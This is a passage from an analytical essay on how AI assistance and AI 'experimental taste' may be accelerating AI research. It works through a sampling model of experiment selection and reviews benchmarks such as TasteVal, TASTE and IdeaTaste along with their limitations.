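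Tom Davidson gives more weight to additional research labour in *Updates from METR report* (2026), arguing that AI assistance has already made progress about twice as fast without running into a shortage of computing for experiments. But Davidson also thinks part of the recent acceleration happened because progress became easier, citing reinforcement learning. Any acceleration that AI labour doesn't explain has to come from ideas being easier to find.

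Progress outside pretraining is large enough to count as a separate technology. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared reasoning models with published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as the overall trend for such models, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models are similar, AI software has at least two large components that advance separately. That is enough to keep progress going when one stalls, as OpenAI's pretraining did, but not to make it smooth.

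### Choosing better draws

Researchers can also get more out of their experiments by choosing them well. Suppose they test only 20 percent of their ideas, but those include 60 percent of the ideas that would have set a record. Each test is then worth three random draws. In general, one test is worth

m = share of record-setting ideas kept / share of all ideas tested

random draws. If researchers choose this well throughout, the best draw is m^(1/α) times as good as it would be with the same number of random tests.

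*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures something close to m for AI systems, called experimental taste. On each of eight AI research problems, the model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each problem is the standard for comparison.

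The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing than the best expert to reach the same result, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. For the three values of α from the earlier worked example, this would eventually raise efficiency by the following factors:

| α | Gain from m = 2.3 |
|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.4-fold |
| 1.0 | 2.3-fold |
| 0.48 | 5.7-fold |

The full gain takes time because better choices improve only new draws. If inputs triple every year and α = 1, efficiency after one year would be 1.9 times what it would otherwise have been.

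Since December 2025 the multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. If that continued and AI systems chose all experiments, the effective number of draws would eventually grow 3.5 times as fast as it does from growing inputs alone. But on this trend, AI models matched the best experts less than four months before Opus 5.5 appeared, so better choices of experiments by AI probably came too late to cause the February 2026 break.

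The final scores, however, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. If scores rise in proportion to m^(1/α), α was about 1 before December 2025 and has been about 4.9 since. A fixed Pareto distribution does not allow such a change. One possible reason is that results on these problems get harder to improve near the experts' level. Each further gain would then take much more computing, so a slightly better researcher would appear to save a great deal of it.

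Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that their multiplier applies to experiments done one after another. A twofold multiplier means reaching a result in half the time on the same chips, not in the same time on half as many. The two differ because a longer series of experiments gives a researcher more chances to learn from earlier results. They would be equivalent if the draws were independent. Taste is valuable because results carry information about what to try next, which the basic sampling model leaves out.

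TasteVal gives the AI a problem to work on, and the evidence on how well AI chooses problems is less favourable. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best result they highlight is from Claude Fable 5, which agreed with experienced researchers' judgements 60 percent of the time. They estimate that other human researchers would agree 77 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The AI agents were better at finding the directions a field was taking than at turning them into the specific approaches people pursued.

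Both tests give higher scores for agreement with people, which may be a poor guide to m. A system that always ranks conventional proposals highest could score well and still reject the rare ideas that set records. If it selects 20 percent of all ideas for testing but only 10 percent of the record-setting ones, m is 0.5, and selecting the same number at random would find twice as many record-setting ideas on average.
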